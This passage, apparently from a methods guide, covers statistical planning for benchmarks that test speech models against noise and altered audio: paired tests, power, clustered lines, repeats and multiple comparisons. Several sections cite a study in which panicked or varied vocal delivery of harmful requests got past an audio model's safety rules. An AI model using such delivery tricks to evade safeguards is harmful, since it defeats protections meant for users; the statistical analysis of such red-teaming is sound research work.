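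Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of McNemar's test in 9,595 scenarios. They advise against the exact version used above because it misses too many real effects. They prefer the mid-$p$ version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact $p$. This gives a mid-$p$ of 0.027 for the car horn. The mid-$p$ test's false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, but it isn't guaranteed to stay within that limit in others.

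The choice between the exact $p$ and the mid-$p$ can decide whether a difference is significant at the 0.05 level. If the horn had broken 14 replies instead of 15, the exact $p$ would be 0.064 and the mid-$p$ 0.041. The designer should therefore choose the test before seeing the results. Publishing the outcome for every line lets readers run a different test, which they can't do with CAA's averages.

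### Planning the number of lines

Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. Let $\psi$ be the share of lines whose result changes in either direction, and $\delta$ the net loss. For a 5% test with 80% power, the number of lines needed is about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Medical researchers use this formula to compare two tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. If 20% of lines change, detecting a net loss of 10 points takes about 155 lines, and detecting a net loss of 5 points takes about 625. Miller's more general formula gives 149 and 620 lines, which is similar.

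On the same assumption, CAA's 360 pairs for changed words can detect a loss of about 7 points, its 180 pairs for each tone about 9, and its groups of 120 about 11. A group of 40 can detect only a loss of about 19 points or more, which would happen only if almost every changed reply got worse.

The designer has to estimate $\psi$ before the main test. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits based on the two failure rates. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates for clean and altered speech, then

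$$|p_1-p_2| \le \psi \le p_1+p_2-2p_1p_2.$$

The upper limit applies when a line's clean and altered results are independent. For failure rates of 20% and 30%, $\psi$ lies between 10% and 38%, so the test needs between 76 and 296 lines. A pilot can narrow this range, and so can submitting the clean files twice. If 12% of replies change between two clean runs, $\psi$ is unlikely to be below 12% with a horn added.

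A benchmark with too few lines can miss real effects and exaggerate the ones it detects. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that such underpowered tests were common in language research and warned about this exaggeration. Suppose a horn lowers a model's true score by 5 points and changes the result on 20% of the 120 lines tested. The test has only about a 23% chance of detecting the loss. The measured loss must also reach about 8 points to be significant at the 5% level, so every significant loss overstates the true one by more than half.

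Failing to detect damage isn't evidence of robustness either. If the measured net loss is 2 points with an interval from −5 to 9, the true loss could still be serious. Before claiming that a model withstands the horn, the designer should choose the largest acceptable loss, such as 5 points, and run an equivalence test, which checks that a 90% interval for the net loss lies entirely between −5 and 5. If the true loss is zero and 20% of results change, the model needs about 685 lines for an 80% chance of passing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines tests of this kind with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should show no difference.

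### When lines resemble one another

The formulas so far assume that each line is an independent draw. Four lines from the same *Friends* scene share a topic and a style of humour, so a model that copes badly with one may cope badly with the rest. If lines come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

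independent lines. With 120 lines in groups of four and a correlation of 0.2, this is $120/1.6 = 75$. At a failure rate of 20%, the margin grows from 7 to 9 points.

The effect can be much larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was 3.05 times as large after allowing for the shared passages. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. On another reading test, the standard error rose by just 10%. Because the effect varies so much between tests, the designer has to measure the correlation in the benchmark's own results.

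Many more lines share a voice than share a scene, so even a weak correlation between lines in the same voice matters. If each of four synthetic voices reads 30 of the 120 lines and that correlation is 0.05, the lines give about as much information as 49 independent ones. The same applies when dozens of files share one recording of a car horn. With only one voice, the designer can't estimate the correlation, and extra lines won't show how the model handles other voices. Extra lines also won't close the gap between synthetic and human speech that Tuncer and colleagues measured.

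Human recordings need the same care. Qian and Li had three people each record the same 20 harmful requests in a panicked voice, and 25 of the 60 recordings got past the model's safety rules. They caution that the 60 results aren't independent. Treating them as independent gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but if the three recordings of each request always had the same outcome, the margin would be about 22.

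For a paired comparison, the correlation that matters is between the changes from clean to altered speech. Let $d_i$ be the change for line $i$ and $\bar d$ the average change. Miller's standard error for grouped pairs can be written as

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2},$$

where $g$ runs over the groups. If the changes within a scene tend to go in the same direction, they add up before the squaring, and the standard error rises.

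The designer can also use a bootstrap, which resamples whole scenes from the results, with replacement, thousands of times and recalculates the average each time. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this. Neither method is reliable with very few groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped benchmarks, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals of the right width.

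### More lines or more repeats

Submitting the same file again reduces the randomness in a model's replies but provides no information about other lines. Let $V$ be the variance in true success rates between lines, $R$ the average variance between replies to the same line, and $K$ the number of replies per line. The variance of the benchmark's average score is

$$\frac{V+R/K}{n}.$$

In one of Miller's examples, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so $V = 1/12$ and $R = 1/6$. The table shows the 95% margins for several ways of running such a test:

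| Lines | Replies per line | Total replies | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 120 | ±8.9 points |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | ±6.1 points |
| 120 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±5.2 points |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | ±4.0 points |

One reply to each of 600 lines gives a smaller margin of error than any number of repeats on 120 lines. A designer who submits 120 lines five times each and enters $n = 600$ in the usual formula would report ±4.0 points when the real margin is ±6.1.

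Repeats are more useful in paired comparisons, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between lines. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one reply per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Repeats are also cheap. A new line needs a rendering, a paraphrase and several listeners, while a repeat needs only another call to the model and another rating. Let $V_d$ be the variance in true damage between lines, and $R_d$ the variance that a single clean and altered reply add to the measured damage. If preparing a line costs $c_1$ and one more pair of replies costs $c_2$, the best number of repeats for a fixed budget is

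$$K=\sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2}\cdot\frac{R_d}{V_d}}.$$

In Miller's second example, $R_d$ is three times $V_d$. If a new line costs 12 times as much as another pair of replies, the best choice is six repeats.

Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute for repeats. If a model gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time, it may get it right every time at temperature 0, and it may always get wrong a question it used to get right 40% of the time. In Miller's example, this removes the variance between replies but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single reply stays the same, but repeats no longer reduce it.

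### When a benchmark makes many comparisons

CAA has six models and eight altered conditions, so comparing every condition with clean speech takes 48 tests. If no alteration had any effect, about 5% of those tests would still be significant by chance, an average of $48 \times 0.05 = 2.4$. If a report highlighted two or three significant results, they could all be due to chance.

Holm's correction limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The designer sorts the $p$ values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $0.05/48$, the next with $0.05/47$ and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. The car horn's $p$ value of 0.041 is far above $0.05/48$, or about 0.001. Meeting that threshold with 20 changed lines would require a split of at least 18 to 2. Planning for this stricter threshold raises the number of lines needed to detect a 10-point loss from about 155 to about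 335.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, so it suits a first search for weaknesses that the designer will test again.

Even very large benchmarks have this problem. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores for nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were small enough (0.8 to 1.3 points) that they could have been due to chance. Only total scores were available, so the analysis couldn't use a paired test, which compares models question by question and might have confirmed some of those gaps.

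A benchmark with fewer planned comparisons needs less correction for multiple testing. The designer could name one main condition in advance, such as background chatter at 5 dB, and label the rest as exploratory. With six models, the strictest significance threshold is then $0.05/6$, or about 0.008.

Comparing the robustness of two models requires its own test. Suppose model A loses 8 points with a $p$ of 0.04 and model B loses 6 points with a $p$ of 0.15. These results don't show that B is more robust, because the difference between the losses is 2 points, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The test should compare A's change with B's change on each line. If 20% of each model's results change and the two models' changes are unrelated, detecting a 10-point difference between their losses takes roughly 300 lines, about twice as many as detecting a 10-point loss in one model.

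### Equal numbers of attempts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike quantities.

Qian and Li's study of spoken delivery shows how much the number of attempts can matter. A neutral reading got past Qwen2-Audio's safety rules for 4 of 95 requests. When the researchers counted a request as successful if any of six deliveries worked, the total was 44. The gap between 4% and 46% includes the effect of five extra attempts. If six neutral attempts were independent and each succeeded at the original rate, the success rate would be

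$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{4}{95}\right)^6 \approx 23\%.$$

Attempts aren't independent, so a fair control needs six actual neutral readings of every request. Qian and Li acknowledge that the two figures are based on different numbers of attempts.

Their results for single deliveries don't have this problem. The panicked reading succeeded on 38 of the 95 requests, with one attempt at each. Even if none of those 38 overlapped with the four neutral successes, McNemar's test would give a $p$ below one in ten million, so the pooled figure isn't needed to show that delivery mattered.

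The same mistake can occur in a test of ordinary noise. Each of CAA's MELD lines has five altered files and one clean file. Suppose a designer counts a line as broken if any of the five altered files gets a bad reply. If the model fails at random 5% of the time, harmless alterations would appear to break 23% of lines. The clean file should also get five attempts, with the line counted as broken if any of them gets a bad reply.

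### Two ways to spend 2,000 files

Suppose a designer has a budget for 2,000 audio files and submits each to the model once. Each line comes from a different scene, and each of four voices speaks 500 of them.

A broad design uses 200 lines, each in ten versions: two clean readings, changed words, changed tone, three audible noises, two inaudible tones and a processing-only control. A deep design uses 500 lines, each in four versions: two clean readings and background chatter at 10 dB and 5 dB. The figures below assume that 20% of results change and 20% of replies fail. They do not account for correlation between lines in the same voice.

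| | Broad: 200 lines | Deep: 500 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Alterations compared with clean speech | 7 | 2 |
| Smallest loss detectable with 80% power, one planned test | 8.8 points | 5.6 points |
| The same, using the strictest threshold for all the alterations | 11.1 points | 6.2 points |
| Margin on the failure rate for one voice | ±11 points | ±7 points |

The broad design suits a developer who doesn't yet know where a model is weak. It can find an alteration that breaks one reply in eight, but it can't reliably rank birdsong, horns and chatter if their effects differ by only a few points. The deep design provides no information about changed words or tone, but it can show whether chatter at 5 dB lowers a model's score by 7 points, which a company might need to know before putting a voice assistant in cafés.

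A designer who needs both kinds of answer can split the budget into two stages. The first stage uses 80 lines in ten versions each (800 files) and can detect a loss of about 14 points in a single planned test. It also gives an estimate of $\psi$ for planning the second stage, which uses 300 new lines in four versions each (1,200 files) to test the one or two alterations that did the most damage. The second stage needs new lines because the alteration that looked worst on the first 80 probably did so partly by chance.
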